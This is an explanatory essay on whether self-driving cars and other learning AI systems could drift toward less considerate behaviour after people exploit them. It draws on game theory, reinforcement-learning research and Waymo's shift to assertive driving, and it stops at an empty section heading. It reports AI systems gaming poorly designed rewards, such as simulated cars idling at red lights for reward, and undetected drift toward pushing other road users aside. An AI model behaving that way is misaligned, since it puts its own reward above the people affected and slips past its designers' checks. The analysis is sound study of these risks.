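# Would benevolent self-driving cars learn aggression from human drivers? How learning from interaction could change an AI's disposition

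## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

A self-driving car has to settle with human drivers, many times an hour, who goes first. If its makers have built it to be considerate, human drivers may take advantage of it, and if it also learns from experience, that treatment may change how it behaves. In June 2021 the philosopher Ophelia Deroy of LMU Munich discussed this with Alan Burdick for a New York Times science newsletter headed "Why A.I. Should Be Afraid of Us". She said that an AI put on the road and programmed to be benevolent should become less kind to people, because otherwise it will be stuck in traffic forever. The broader question is whether bad treatment makes any AI that keeps learning from the people it deals with, such as a chatbot or a warehouse robot, treat people worse.

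A benevolent machine, as the term is used here, gives weight to other people's interests as well as to its own task. It does not always have to yield. A car can take its turn at a junction and still give weight to the other driver's interests by leaving that driver ample room to stop.

Deroy was senior author of *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021), which came out the same month. In the study, people played short games for money with either another person or an AI. Players expected both to cooperate but exploited the AI more. Exploiting a partner means taking advantage of their expected cooperation, as when a driver cuts in expecting the self-driving car to brake.

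The claim about traffic depends on three steps. People have to exploit a machine they expect to be kind. The machine has to learn from this, which it can't do if its software is fixed. And it has to become less kind as a result, though it might instead become better at judging gaps or more willing to take another route. The 2021 experiments tested only the first step. The AI player in them did not learn, and its moves mimicked those of human players in the same games. Karpus and colleagues offer the other two steps as a conjecture about later machines, which could use data from their own dealings with people and, having learned to expect less cooperation, "may end up being less cooperative too".

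"Should" is also ambiguous. It can make a forecast ("the rain should stop by noon") or a recommendation ("you should see a doctor"). The paper's conjecture is a forecast, but Jurgis Karpus, one of the researchers, has also raised the question of what the car's designers should do. In LMU Munich's announcement of the study, *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* (2021), he asks whether a polite car that nobody lets in from a side road should become "less polite and more aggressive in order to be useful".

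Deroy's reason, that the car will otherwise be stuck, directly supports the recommendation, because a taxi that cannot join traffic is of little use. It supports the forecast only if waiting lowers the car's reward in training and training continues, in some form, after the car goes on the road. Otherwise, getting stuck would not teach the car to drive differently. The recommendation could be sound even if no car ever learned anything from being exploited, because engineers can make the change by hand. Deroy also says in the announcement that fixing the AI "is not the whole story", and the paper calls for policies that address how people behave.

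"Less kind" also has two meanings here, more assertive and more aggressive, and evidence that cars learn to be assertive is weak evidence that they would learn to be aggressive. Assertive driving means taking one's turn, or a gap, when it is safe. A car that stops letting everyone in ahead of it has become more assertive, and its passengers would probably call that an improvement. Aggressive driving imposes risk on others or takes their right of way, for example by forcing a cyclist to swerve.

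### What can change, and how

A self-driving car's policy is the rule, usually a trained network, by which it chooses its action in each situation. Its objective is what training rewards, or what a planner (software that compares possible manoeuvres before picking one) maximises, such as a mix of progress, safety and comfort. The same objective can lead to different policies. If one car is trained in a town where drivers let each other in and another in a town where they don't, the second may well learn to leave smaller gaps, because large gaps slow it down more there. Someone watching the second car could not tell from its driving whether its objective differed from the first car's.

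A system's disposition is its stable tendency to treat people in a certain way across many situations. Its policy, predictions and objective produce this tendency together. An observer could establish a car's disposition by watching it for long enough. One rude merge is no evidence of it, and a hundred rude merges at the same awkward ramp are weak evidence, because they all come from one situation. Drift is a change in disposition that nobody chose and that builds up through learning after deployment.

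Whether drift can happen depends a good deal on how the system learns. In online learning, the system updates its parameters (the numbers inside the network that fix its behaviour) from its own experience while it is in use, and nobody checks the changes before they affect its driving. In batch retraining, engineers collect experience, train a new version away from the road, test it and then release it. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a cycle of this kind for the company's robotaxis, as does its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

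In-context adaptation changes a system's behaviour within an encounter or conversation without changing its parameters. A car adapts in context when it keeps its distance from a driver who has been weaving for the past half minute, and so does a chatbot that turns curt with a rude user. The change ends with the encounter unless someone keeps the recording and trains on it. For example, a fleet might react to pushy drivers one at a time for a year, and its makers might then use the recordings in batch retraining, which could make those temporary reactions a lasting part of the next version's behaviour.

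A car could also pick up bad driving habits more simply, by copying them. A network that learns from recordings of human driving will reproduce some human habits even if no one has ever cut in front of it. Deroy's claim is about how cars respond to being exploited, so evidence about copying bears on it only indirectly.

### Four explanations of one merge

Suppose two lanes narrow to one at a place where drivers customarily take turns merging. A self-driving car used to leave a long gap there, and two or three cars at a time would slip in ahead of it. Now it follows the car ahead closely and lets nobody in out of turn, and a driver in the other lane has to brake. A bystander could explain the change in at least four ways.

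The car may have changed only its estimate of this driver. Its prediction software has detected the other vehicle speeding up twice as the gap opened and now assigns a high probability to the driver barging in, so the car closes the gap early. Its policy and objective have not changed, and it will leave the long gap again for the next, gentler driver. This is in-context adaptation, not drift. But if months of learning have raised the probability that the software assigns to any driver barging in, the car now treats everybody with less consideration, even though its objective is still the same. That is a change of disposition, and it is drift if nobody chose it. In the 2021 conjecture, too, the expectation changes first and cooperation declines afterwards.

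Or the policy may have changed, so that the network now closes a gap it once left open for the same driver with the same predicted behaviour. Over many merges, closing the gap earned more reward, because the objective had always counted progress and letting people in slowed the car. This is drift if the new behaviour also appears at roundabouts, crossings and car parks and nobody chose it. If it appears only at this merge, it is a local habit rather than a disposition.

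A change in the objective would be more serious. For example, the planner might go from giving another driver's delay half the weight of its own to giving it a tenth. An objective written by engineers does not change like this by itself, but one learned partly from data, such as passengers' ratings, could. If passengers hate waiting, their ratings could gradually train the system to give less weight to other people's time. This would be the worst kind of drift if nobody intended it and it affected how the car treats people generally. The car would make others wait longer to save itself time, even in situations where no one had ever exploited it.

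The remaining possibility is that the makers changed the car. In late 2025, people saw Waymo's cars changing lanes abruptly and making illegal U-turns. According to the interview in KRWG's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), the company said it had changed the cars' programming to make them "confidently assertive". Because the company chose the new driving style, it is not drift, even if some of the results were unwelcome.

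Batch retraining makes this last case harder to judge. Engineers might retrain a car on a year of road data, check the new version for crashes and comfort, and release it without noticing that it has also become less courteous. The loss of courtesy counts as drift because the engineers did not choose it, even though they chose to release the new version.

### Two games on a narrow road

Behavioural scientists study encounters like the merge as games, situations in which each player's result depends on what both players choose. The best known is the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans exploited AI partners more readily than Japanese players did. It explains the dilemma with the example of two cars entering a narrow passage beside a broken-down truck from opposite ends. If both slow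 down, they pass each other safely. If one slows and the other pushes on, the second gets through quickly and the first has to brake. If both push on, both have to stop, and getting past each other takes longer than if both had slowed.

In Chicken, too, each driver hopes that the other will give way, but if neither does, both get their worst result, as in a head-on crash. The table pairs the choices on the road with the points from the 2021 experiments, where each point was worth two US cents. The first number in each pair is the car's score, and the second is the other driver's.

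| The car | The other driver | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| slows | slows | 70, 70 | 70, 70 |
| slows | pushes on | 0, 100 | 20, 100 |
| pushes on | slows | 100, 0 | 100, 20 |
| pushes on | pushes on | 30, 30 | 0, 0 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) sets out the order of payoffs that makes the first game a dilemma: exploiting a cooperator has the highest payoff, then mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, and cooperating with a defector has the lowest. Each driver therefore does better by pushing on, whether the other slows (100 rather than 70) or pushes on (30 rather than 0). But if both push on, they get 30 each, when they could have had 70 each by slowing. Chicken swaps the last two payoffs in the order, so a driver does best by pushing on if the other will slow and by slowing if the other won't.

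This casts doubt on the step from "people exploit the car" to "the car becomes less kind". In Chicken, a car whose objective counts only its own points earns 70p + 20(1 − p) on average by slowing and 100p by pushing on, where p is the probability that the other driver slows. The two are equal at p = 0.4, and below that the car does better to slow. So a car that learns that people hardly ever give way to robots should yield more, and it ends up stuck, the outcome Deroy warned of. Being tough helps the car in this game only if other drivers come to expect it and start giving way, which takes repeated encounters between the public and cars that people can recognise.

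In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the selfish car has nothing to learn because it pushes on from the start. Suppose a benevolent car values each of the other driver's points at a fraction w of one of its own. Against a driver who slows, slowing is worth 70 + 70w to the car and pushing on is worth 100. Against a driver who pushes on, slowing is worth 100w and pushing on is worth 30 + 30w. In both cases, slowing is worth more when w is above 3/7, or about 0.43. With these payoffs, then, a car benevolent enough to slow for a driver who slows will also slow for one who pushes on, whatever it believes about the other driver.

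Exploitation can wear that kindness down only if something else is also true. The weight w might fall, which would be a change in the objective. The encounters might repeat, so that a player can use its present move to reward or punish earlier moves, a possibility the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses at length. Or the car might cooperate only when it expects cooperation in return. People tend to behave this way. In nearly all the 2021 games, players cooperated more often when they predicted that the other side would. A machine that learned to play by copying people would probably pick up the same dependence, so the forecast is plausible for such a machine.

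Whether a real merge is more like the Prisoner's Dilemma or Chicken depends largely on speed. At walking pace, a stand-off only delays the drivers by a few seconds, so the Prisoner's Dilemma is a fair model. Chicken is a closer model on a motorway, where a stand-off results in a collision.

There are four competing views of Deroy's claim. The first is that the forecast is right, and exploitation will teach a benevolent machine to be less kind. The second is that designers decide how cars behave, so if cars become less kind, it will be the designers' doing. The third is that a machine can be firm with people who try to exploit it and remain benevolent. The fourth is that learning from people can change an AI's whole character, far beyond the setting in which it learned. These views differ on whether people exploit cooperative machines, whether toughness learned in one setting spreads to others,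 and whether makers can prevent an AI's character from drifting or would at least notice it.

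## The case that an exploited benevolent machine becomes less kind

On the first view, Deroy's forecast comes true as long as training rewards the car for making progress and people don't let it in when it is polite. The car does not have to resent anyone or copy anyone's bad manners.

### Push or wait

Suppose the car at the merge has only two options. It can push, which means moving into the gap and relying on the other driver to brake, or it can wait. A push earns the car 1 point if the other driver yields and costs it c points if the driver does not. Waiting costs w points. (In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, w was the weight the car gave to the other driver's points. From here on it is the cost of waiting.) If the driver yields with probability p, a push is worth p − (1 − p)c on average and waiting is worth −w. Pushing is therefore the better choice when

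p > (c − w) / (1 + c)

Let c be 9, so that a failed push is nine times as bad as a successful push is good. If the penalty for waiting is 0.5, the car does better to push only when p is above 0.85. If the penalty is 3, the threshold drops to 0.60.

Exploitation raises w, the number of points the car expects to lose by waiting. Suppose it loses half a point for every driver who goes ahead of it. In a town where the next driver always lets it in, a car that waits loses 0.5 points. In a town where only one driver in six lets it in, an average of six go first, and the car loses an average of 3 points. The car's objective is the same in both towns, but the best policy may differ.

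Exploitation can make waiting worse for the car without making pushing any less likely to work, because w depends on what drivers do when the car holds back and p depends on what they do when it doesn't. A driver who cuts in because the car will brake has a good reason to stop once it is clear that the car isn't braking. If drivers are simply stubborn, p falls too. A low p favours waiting, as in the Chicken example above, where a car that learned that people rarely give way did better to yield. With stubborn drivers, then, the argument holds only while p stays above the new, lower threshold.

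The argument also applies to a benevolent car. Suppose the objective also subtracts k points for the trouble the car causes a driver who yields, a penalty engineers call a courtesy term. The threshold becomes (c − w) / (1 + c − k). With k at 0.5, it is 0.89 when the penalty for waiting is 0.5 and 0.63 when that penalty is 3. The benevolent car's threshold for pushing is slightly higher than the selfish car's, but exploitation changes its best policy in the same way.

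### How a learner gets there

Reinforcement learning can shape the car's behavior without anyone working out this formula for it. The system tries actions, receives a reward after each, and adjusts its policy to favor the actions that earned more. Training usually adds some randomness, so even a car that nearly always waits will occasionally push.

Suppose drivers yield to a push seven times in ten. A push is then worth 0.7 − 2.7, or −2. While waiting is worth −0.5, the car's occasional pushes do worse than waiting, and training makes them rarer. Then people find out that the car always gives way, and the value of waiting falls. Once it drops below −2, the occasional pushes do better, and training makes them more common, even if the car has no concept of being exploited.

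The other drivers also learn. A driver who has had to brake twice for this kind of car will probably expect to brake a third time, so p rises. The table shows the example at four stages.

| Stage | w | p | Value of pushing | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers let the car in | 0.5 | 0.7 | −2 | −0.5 | wait |
| Drivers exploit it | 3 | 0.7 | −2 | −3 | push |
| Drivers have learned that it pushes | 3 | 0.9 | 0 | −3 | push |
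| Drivers become courteous again | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.5 | push |

The last row is the most worrying because the car keeps pushing even though the drivers are as courteous as they were at the start. It does so because 0.9 is above the old threshold of 0.85. The car would go back to waiting only if people stopped yielding to it, and drivers have little reason to do that when a car is pushing. A period of bad treatment could therefore have a lasting effect on a learner's behavior even though its objective never changed.

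There is some evidence that people give way to a machine that does not always yield. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, had 27 people each cross 20 times in front of a small self-driving vehicle. Its controller became more likely to slow the vehicle as it and the pedestrian got closer, but it was never certain to do so. Pedestrians won 57% of the contested moments and the vehicle won the rest. Hardly any pedestrians had yielded at four metres from the collision point, but if the vehicle had not yielded first, nearly all had by the time they reached it.

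The test was very gentle, though, because the vehicle moved at 0.2 metres per second and carried a person who could stop it. That person had to make three emergency stops, each time because a participant was deliberately testing whether the vehicle would stop. Soni and Fox also moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the contests close, so the results can't show whether people yield more with experience. The rise in p in the table's third row is therefore still only a plausible conjecture.

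A company would be unlikely to let a car try random pushes on a public road, so most of this learning would take place in simulation. *Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a learner that has to merge into a lane with almost no gaps. It has no explicit model of how other drivers behave and learns by trial and error how to get one of them to make room. Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019), in *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, gave their learner a running estimate of how cooperative each nearby driver was, and it got stuck less often than planners that computed each move while driving. No one exploited either learner, but part of what both learned from being rewarded for merging was how to make others give way.

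In a simulator, p depends on how the developers set up the other drivers. *Apollo World* (2026) presents simulated traffic that developers can make conservative or aggressive. Conservative traffic tends to yield, while aggressive traffic puts pressure on the car under test. In dense encounters, the tested car's collision rate was 2.1% at the most conservative setting, 3.8% at the default and 15.6% at the most aggressive.

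Simulated drivers can also be more passive than intended. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) found that training against reactive drivers was essential for learning to negotiate. But the researchers suspected that these drivers became passive over six-second runs, and they got the most robust results by mixing in recorded human driving. A car trained among passive drivers will overestimate how likely others are to yield, and will push too much on a real road. To a bystander, it would look just like a car that had become aggressive because people exploited it.

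### Robots that freeze and pedestrians who win

Roboticists were writing about machines getting stuck among people a decade before Deroy's remark. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the "freezing robot problem" in 2010, and Trautman's *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013) explains it in full. A robot crossing a busy room predicts where each person will go, treats those places as blocked, with a margin for uncertainty, and looks for a path through the remaining space. In a dense crowd no space remains, so the robot stops or takes a long and sometimes dangerous detour.

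Trautman shows that the obvious remedy, predicting people better, can't be enough. Even if the robot knew everyone's future path exactly, adding people to a room of fixed size would eventually leave no free floor. Two people walking shoulder to shoulder block the robot, although they would happily part for it. Humans get through crowds because everyone makes a little room for everyone else, and the robot's planner leaves this out. In the formula, the planner treats p as zero, however willing people are to make way.

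So in the original problem nobody exploits the robot, and the solution is to give it a more accurate belief about people. Trautman considers two ways to do this. The planner could assume that everyone will give way to whatever path the robot picks, but that would make the robot "obnoxious" and potentially dangerous. The thesis instead models the robot as one more member of a crowd in which everyone adjusts to everyone else, and lets observation override that expectation when a particular person doesn't give way.

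Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, over 488 runs. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the cooperative planner did about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A planner without a model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the cooperative one. A tester stayed within a few metres of the robot throughout, which probably affected how the crowd behaved. Even so, the result counts against the idea that a robot has to become less kind to get through a crowd, because among people willing to cooperate it only has to expect their cooperation.

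Later researchers have used the same name for a harder problem, in which people are unwilling to cooperate. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, consider a car that yields to every pedestrian. Once pedestrians understand this, each pedestrian's best choice is to walk out in front of it, and in a busy area the car makes no progress. Expecting them to cooperate won't help, because they don't. Camara and Fox argue that the car needs some small probability of not yielding, so that pedestrians have a reason to hesitate. They call deliberate collisions unethical and look for milder deterrents, such as coming uncomfortably close. Their recommendation would make a stuck car less deferential by design.

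The urban planning scholar Adam Millard-Ball had made a similar argument about whole cities. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) models the crosswalk as a game of Chicken, and his summary, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), explains the reasoning. Pedestrians today usually wait for cars even when they have the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or distracted and a pedestrian has far more to lose. A self-driving car will be sober, attentive and law-abiding, so people can cross in front of it "with impunity" as long as it has room to brake. A good way to win at Chicken is to prefer death to losing, but no carmaker can sell a car that behaves that way. Cyclists gain the same advantage as pedestrians, and so do other self-driving cars, which can cut in because the car behind will brake.

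The argument assumes that people can tell which cars drive themselves. According to The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell*, Millard-Ball writes that they may not be able to while self-driving cars are being introduced gradually among human-driven ones. A robotaxi with sensors on its roof is easier to recognize.

In Millard-Ball's account, the cars stay as cautious as ever, trips shift to walking and cycling, and planners either fence pedestrians off the road or give them more of it. He explains why the cars would come to lose a lot of time waiting. Deroy's forecast that the cars will become less kind needs the further assumption that something can change their policy in response.

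### Planners that count on people to react

Cars can also become pushier when nobody exploits them, because their planners get better. Planners traditionally predicted where a human driver would go and kept out of the way. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes a planner that predicts how a driver would respond to each manoeuvre the car might make, then picks the manoeuvre with the best result for the car given that response. It bases these predictions on an estimate, learned from examples of human driving, of what the driver is trying to achieve.

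The car began to use people's reactions. It merged in front of a driver to slow them down, and it blocked two lanes to send someone into a third. At an intersection it backed up slightly so that the other driver would go first. These moves came out of the optimisation rather than being programmed by the researchers, and tests with human users suggested that they worked on real people. In a later version of the work, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) found that the car travelled more efficiently than one that treated people as moving obstacles. The car also inched forward at intersections to see whether the other driver would let it through.

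A similar planner uses a similar tactic in the simulations in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), where the car brakes in front of a fast driver to get the driver to change lanes.

The formula shows why a car with a better planner can be pushier. A planner that predicts the other driver will carry on regardless in effect sets p to zero, so with c at 9, it would not push unless waiting lost it more than 9 points. With an accurate model of how people react, its estimate of p might rise to 0.9, making pushing the better choice even when waiting loses only 0.5 points. Nobody has mistreated the car, and its objective has not changed. It was polite before only because its planner did not predict that people would brake.

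Sun, Zhan and colleagues write in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) that as planners improved, autonomous cars went "from too conservative to too aggressive", cutting people off and inching forward to go first. Selfish objectives had caused no trouble while planners only predicted what people would do and avoided them. In one of their simulations, a car with a purely selfish objective turns left across the path of an oncoming driver, who has to brake.

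This supports part of the first view by showing that rewarding progress and comfort can lead to pushy driving without anyone asking for it. But it weakens another part, because if future cars are pushier, that would be poor evidence for Deroy's forecast. Better planning could explain the change without any exploitation.

These planners also provide little evidence about how a car would fare against people trying to exploit it. According to Sun and colleagues, the usual simplification is that the human only responds to the car and never tries to influence it. This leaves out a driver who cuts in because the car will brake. Not every result of such planning is unkind. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, an overview of this line of work, describes the resulting driving as more assertive and more efficient, and in many settings safer.

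### Where the argument can fail

If a failed push is bad enough, exploitation hardly matters. With c at 1,000, the threshold is about 0.998 when the penalty for waiting is 0.5 and 0.996 when it is 3, so the car will wait for almost everyone in either town. This is probably the best objection to the argument, since a crash is thousands of times worse than a short delay.

It is weaker than it looks. Most failed pushes do not end in a crash. The car starts to move, the other driver keeps coming, and the car brakes. If the typical penalty for that is 2, the threshold is 0.5 when the penalty for waiting is 0.5. When the penalty for waiting is 3, the car does better to push whatever the other driver is likely to do. Inching forward is a push with a small penalty for failure, which may be why optimising planners come up with it so readily.

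Penalties for collisions have also been surprisingly low in research. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, calculated how much crashing would be acceptable under various published reward functions. Even under the most risk-averse, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers. Those functions were for research systems, and a company that has to answer for its crashes will surely set stricter ones. But there is a practical reason to keep the penalty modest. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, reward a simulated car for the share of its route it completes and end the run if it crashes. They warn that any extra penalty for crashing has to be small, because a car that can't yet drive crashes often, and a large penalty would punish it for setting off at all.

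The argument also fails if the car gains nothing by arriving and loses nothing by waiting. Pushing in can then only make things worse for the car, so it waits indefinitely. Jaeger and colleagues found that something close to this had happened by accident. An older, popular reward function gave the car reward for standing still at red lights. Since lights in the simulator were red most of the time, some cars learned to sit through the green and collect the reward for the next red. Many later stopped doing this but still slowed down as they approached a green light. A designer could deliberately make a car indifferent to delay, but a taxi company would find it hard to do without a reward for progress, so this exception is unlikely to apply.

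People might also exploit the car too rarely to matter, or not at all. The games that Karpus and colleagues ran suggest that people would exploit it, at least for small sums of money, but driving is a different setting. If drivers treat a robotaxi much like any other car, it loses little by waiting and has no exploitation to react to.

The car might also learn nothing in use. If its software is fixed, it will keep leaving the same long gap however many drivers cut in. It can't become less kind on the road by itself, but the next version still could if the company builds simulated traffic from recordings of its cars' encounters. If the real drivers had learned to cut in, the simulated ones will too, and the next version will train in traffic where waiting puts it at a serious disadvantage.

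Engineers may also make the change on purpose, as Waymo's did. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Waymo product director Chris Ludwick says the company needed more assertive cars to expand in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. The reasoning is much the same as in the push-or-wait model. The episode supports the claim that the drawbacks of waiting can become too great on real roads, but not that a car would learn to push by itself.

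Finally, real cars have more than two options. In the simulator *CommonRoad-Game* (2026), a person at a keyboard cut in front of a self-driving car and then stopped. A car that followed a simple distance-keeping rule stopped behind the person. A car with a planner that predicted the person's movement changed lanes and drove on. An exploited car might learn to go round people, or to avoid the junctions where they block it, without becoming less kind. The argument is strongest where the car can't go round, as on a single-lane ramp at rush hour.

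### Benevolence and deference

A car that stops letting everyone in has become less deferential, but not clearly less benevolent. In the derivation, the car subtracts k points from its own score for troubling another driver both before and after people start exploiting it, so the weight it gives to other people's interests has not changed. Some of its pushing may even be for other people's benefit. A stuck car delays everyone behind it, so a car that counts their time as well as its own has more reason to push.

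Still, the car's behaviour affects other road users whatever its objective is, and their loss could be substantial. When the cost of waiting rises from 0.5 to 3, the benevolent car's threshold falls from 0.89 to 0.63. Keeping the threshold at 0.89 would require raising k from 0.5 to about 3.3, which is more than the cost of waiting itself.

The car's new behaviour would also affect the wrong people. Suppose it estimates p separately for each driver, much as the learner of Bouton and colleagues does. When waiting is only a small disadvantage, the car pushes in only on drivers who are more than 89% likely to yield. When waiting becomes a larger disadvantage, it also pushes in on those between 63% and 89%. It still gives way to drivers who yield less than 63% of the time, presumably including the worst bullies. Aggressive drivers would therefore make the car less considerate mainly towards fairly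 cautious ones, who may never have exploited it. Nor does p show whether a driver yields gladly or brakes in fright.

Such a change could count as drift without making the car drive aggressively. If the objective heavily penalizes scaring a cyclist, and fixed rules stop the car from taking anyone's right of way, the most it can learn is to claim its own turn more often. But if the objective counts only damage to the car and time lost, the same exploitation can teach it to force its way through. The derivation works in both cases, but how the car ends up driving depends on the numbers and rules that engineers write.

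## The case that designers, not the cars, decide how the cars behave

On the second view, those numbers and rules determine how the cars behave. Robotaxis do not seem to learn on the road in the way Deroy's forecast requires. A fleet can become less kind only if the people who build and approve each new software version let it. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is a good test case because it has published an outline of how its cars learn and because its cars did become pushier.

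### How a robotaxi learns

In its December 2025 post, Waymo describes three systems based on one large AI model. The Driver chooses the car's path, the Simulator produces artificial traffic, and the Critic grades driving and identifies faults. The full-size models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them and puts a small Driver in the vehicle.

The Driver learns in two loops. In the inner loop it practises in the Simulator and receives rewards or penalties for its actions. This is reinforcement learning, and no real road users take part. The outer loop starts from recordings of real trips:

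1. The Critic goes through the recordings and flags poor driving.
2. Waymo generates a better way of handling each flagged event and adds it to the Driver's training data.
3. The retrained Driver goes through tests in the Simulator, where the Critic checks that the fault has gone.
4. Waymo releases the new version only if its safety process finds no unreasonable risk.

This is batch retraining followed by a readiness check. In its August 2026 post, Waymo says it uses both measurements and expert human judgment to decide whether a version is ready.

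The car itself has one more safeguard, a separate layer of software that checks every path the Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. It blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision, and it would still apply if the Driver had somehow learned to barge. But Waymo mentions no check on manners, and a path that makes someone else wait can be safe and legal, however often the car takes it.

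Waymo doesn't state outright in either post that a car's parameters stay fixed while it drives, but this is a reasonable inference. Testing a version before release would achieve little if each car could then change its own parameters on the road.

Waymo's later posts describe a less direct way of learning than Waymo (2023), which told readers that its Driver could "learn from road events across the entire fleet". That might suggest that when one car is cut off, every other car becomes warier within hours. In McKinsey's *‘The inflection point has arrived’*, an interview about the company's strategy, Waymo executive Saswat Panigrahi says that most of its discoveries and improvements have come directly from simulation. His example, however, starts on the road, with a car in Phoenix doing about 90 miles per hour in a 25 zone, something he had not known people did. What people do around the cars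 still gives Waymo situations to train for, even if the training happens off the road.

The car's predictions of what other road users will do change as it drives, because the onboard model combines camera, lidar and radar readings over time. This is in-context adaptation. Nothing in Waymo's description suggests that after predicting bad behaviour from one driver, the car expects the same from the next, so a day of bad treatment should affect only the car's recordings.

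It is harder to say how far this holds for other companies. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as rivals building "end-to-end" systems, in which a neural network takes in raw sensor data and directly outputs steering commands. The term describes how much of the driving one network does. It doesn't specify when the network learns, so an end-to-end network can be as fixed in use as Waymo's appears to be. Tesla sends its customers new versions of its driving software as downloads, as one would expect from batch retraining, but this does not rule out some updating inside the car. For Wayve and Waabi, the end-to-end design alone doesn't show whether the network learns while in use.

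Practical problems make it doubtful that any large fleet learns online. If every car updated its own parameters, a company with 4,000 cars would soon have 4,000 slightly different drivers, none of which it had tested. After a crash, engineers could not be sure that a fix for one car would work in the others. A company could accept these problems for something minor, such as learning a passenger's preferred temperature, but probably not for merging.

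### Waymo's assertive turn

Engineers were adjusting how these cars drove long before the cars could have learned much from being exploited. Fortune (2015) reported that Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, was designing its cars to cut corners, creep at stop signs and pause less often, as people do. Chris Urmson, who led the project, called the prototypes "a little more cautious than they need to be". In 12 of their 16 minor accidents, a human driver had rear-ended the Google car, possibly because it had braked unexpectedly. So the company had a reason to make its cars less cautious even if no one was taking advantage of them.

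The change that drew public attention came ten years later. In June 2025 William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco who has long studied Waymo's cars, took a San Francisco Chronicle reporter for a ride in one. According to Highways News' *Driverless taxis “beginning to react like humans” in San Francisco*, the car began rolling forward at a crossing before a pedestrian had reached the far side. Riggs said he was seeing much more "anticipation and assertiveness" from the cars.

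David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, gave the company's reasons. The specialists who drive the cars to train them had to obey every traffic law and also get passengers to their destinations in a reasonable time. Waymo had expected a trade-off between the two, but "it wasn't that at all", Margines said, because an assertive driver is more predictable to other people. He also said that the more human habits had made the cars safer, according to SFist, a San Francisco news site, which noted that it had not seen the data.

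In Deroy's argument, the car has to give up some of its kindness to get moving. But if Margines is right, Waymo's cars gave up nothing, because drivers and pedestrians are also better off when they can predict the car. This fits well with his example of a Waymo that has the right of way but brakes and sounds its horn when another car swerves into its path. The Waymo lets the other driver know whose turn it was and still yields to avoid a crash. The rolling start fits less well, because the pedestrian gains nothing from it and some pedestrians will feel hurried.

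By December 2025, Waymo was more explicit about its design intent. Chris Ludwick told The Wall Street Journal that the company needed "confidently assertive" cars to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. He added that regular software updates keep the cars from becoming a nuisance. In one of his examples, a car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck has to break one of two rules, either by crossing a double yellow line or by obstructing traffic. Waymo's cars now cross the line, as most people would. The reporter Katherine Bindley sums up Ludwick's answer as "It's the strategy" in The Journal's *Are Waymos Driving More Like Humans?* (2026), a podcast episode about the same reporting.

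Some of the behaviour people described to Bindley was assertive in the sense used here. When a Waymo and another car reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo used to let the other car go every time. It has become more likely to go if it got there first, she told NPR. That is taking one's turn. Other incidents were different:

- Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo that had made a U-turn in front of a sign forbidding it.
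- At a four-way stop with several lanes, a Waymo set off alongside the car next to it and so avoided waiting its turn. Seconds later it changed lanes without signalling.
- A man in a crosswalk said that a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed the front of it.
- An accountant passed on a friend's story of a Waymo that slowed at a stop sign but never quite stopped.

Going out of turn takes someone else's right of way, so at least one of these cases counts as aggressive. Waymo says it never meant its cars to bend the rules and that it designs them to come to a full stop. Ludwick would not discuss individual incidents.

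The view that designers decide how the cars behave explains the assertive driving the company asked for well, but explains only in part the behaviour it says it did not ask for. The car in San Bruno may have missed the sign. Or a reward for progress may have had side effects that the tests didn't catch, or the Driver may have picked up bad habits from recordings of human driving. The podcast's host asked Bindley whether rogue cars were picking up rolling stops by themselves. She didn't think so, but that was a reporter's opinion, not a finding by Waymo's engineers.

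The Wall Street Journal jokingly compares the cars to a "nice guy who's tired of being taken advantage of", which is almost exactly what Deroy forecast. Waymo's own explanation, given by Ludwick, was about busy streets and passive cars that disrupt traffic. A car can disrupt traffic without anybody exploiting it. One San Francisco passenger told the newspaper that her Waymo once waited several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. They were not exploiting the Waymo, and would presumably have held up any driver unwilling to go round.

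The story that Waymo's cars went from polite to rude is also too simple. In December 2024, six months before the first reports of a change, Ionescu (2024) reported in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* that the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler had recorded more than a dozen Waymos driving past him as he tried to use a marked crosswalk. The cars may already have been less deferential to pedestrians than to drivers. All these accounts come from people who happened to notice a car, and nobody has published a count of how often Waymo's cars yielded before and after the change.

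### What the crash figures say about the change

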